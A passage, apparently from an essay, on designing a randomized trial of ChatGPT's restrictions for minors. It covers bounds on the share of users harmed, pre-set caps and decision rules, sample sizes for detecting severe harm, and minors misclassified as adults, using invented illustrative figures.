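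It should record how users are doing before the trial starts, because this can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of users are well at the start and 20% are not:

| State before the trial | Share of users | Well later, lighter version | Well later, full restrictions | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 80% | 95% | 95% | 0 to 5% |
| Unwell | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0 to 20% |
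| Everyone, earlier state unknown | 100% | 80% | 82% | 0 to 18% |
| Everyone, earlier state known | 100% | 80% | 82% | 0 to 8% |

If OpenAI has set a cap of 10% on the share harmed, the full restrictions pass only because of the earlier records. OpenAI needs to fix the cap, the outcome, the cutoff for "well" and the default version before seeing any results. Otherwise it could pick the combination that gives the answer it wants. In this example, replacing the full restrictions with the lighter version would harm between 2% and 10% of users, so it would just pass the same cap. OpenAI then needs a second rule to choose between the two permitted options. The natural rule is to choose the one with the better average, which is the full restrictions by 2 points.

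A cap on worst-case harm also requires a plan for when the cap falls between the lower and upper limits on harm. One reasonable plan is to stop the trial if the lower limit exceeds the cap, approve the restrictions if the upper limit is below the cap and they do better on average, and otherwise decide using a weight for harm that OpenAI chose in advance. The limits should allow for sampling error.

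Severe harm needs its own analysis, based on the difference between the two groups' rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, a trial needs about 23,500 minors in each group. If a quarter of uncertain accounts belong to minors, each group needs about 94,000 accounts, nearly twice the size of the groups in Nextdoor's trials but a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI would have to measure severe harm in a way that doesn't depend on the chatbot's behaviour. Counting alarming conversations wouldn't work, because teenagers might stop confiding in a chatbot that turns them away.

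Minors whom the system confidently takes for adults would never enter this trial. OpenAI could estimate how many there are by asking a random sample of the users it treats as adults to verify their age, but many of the minors in that sample would probably decline.
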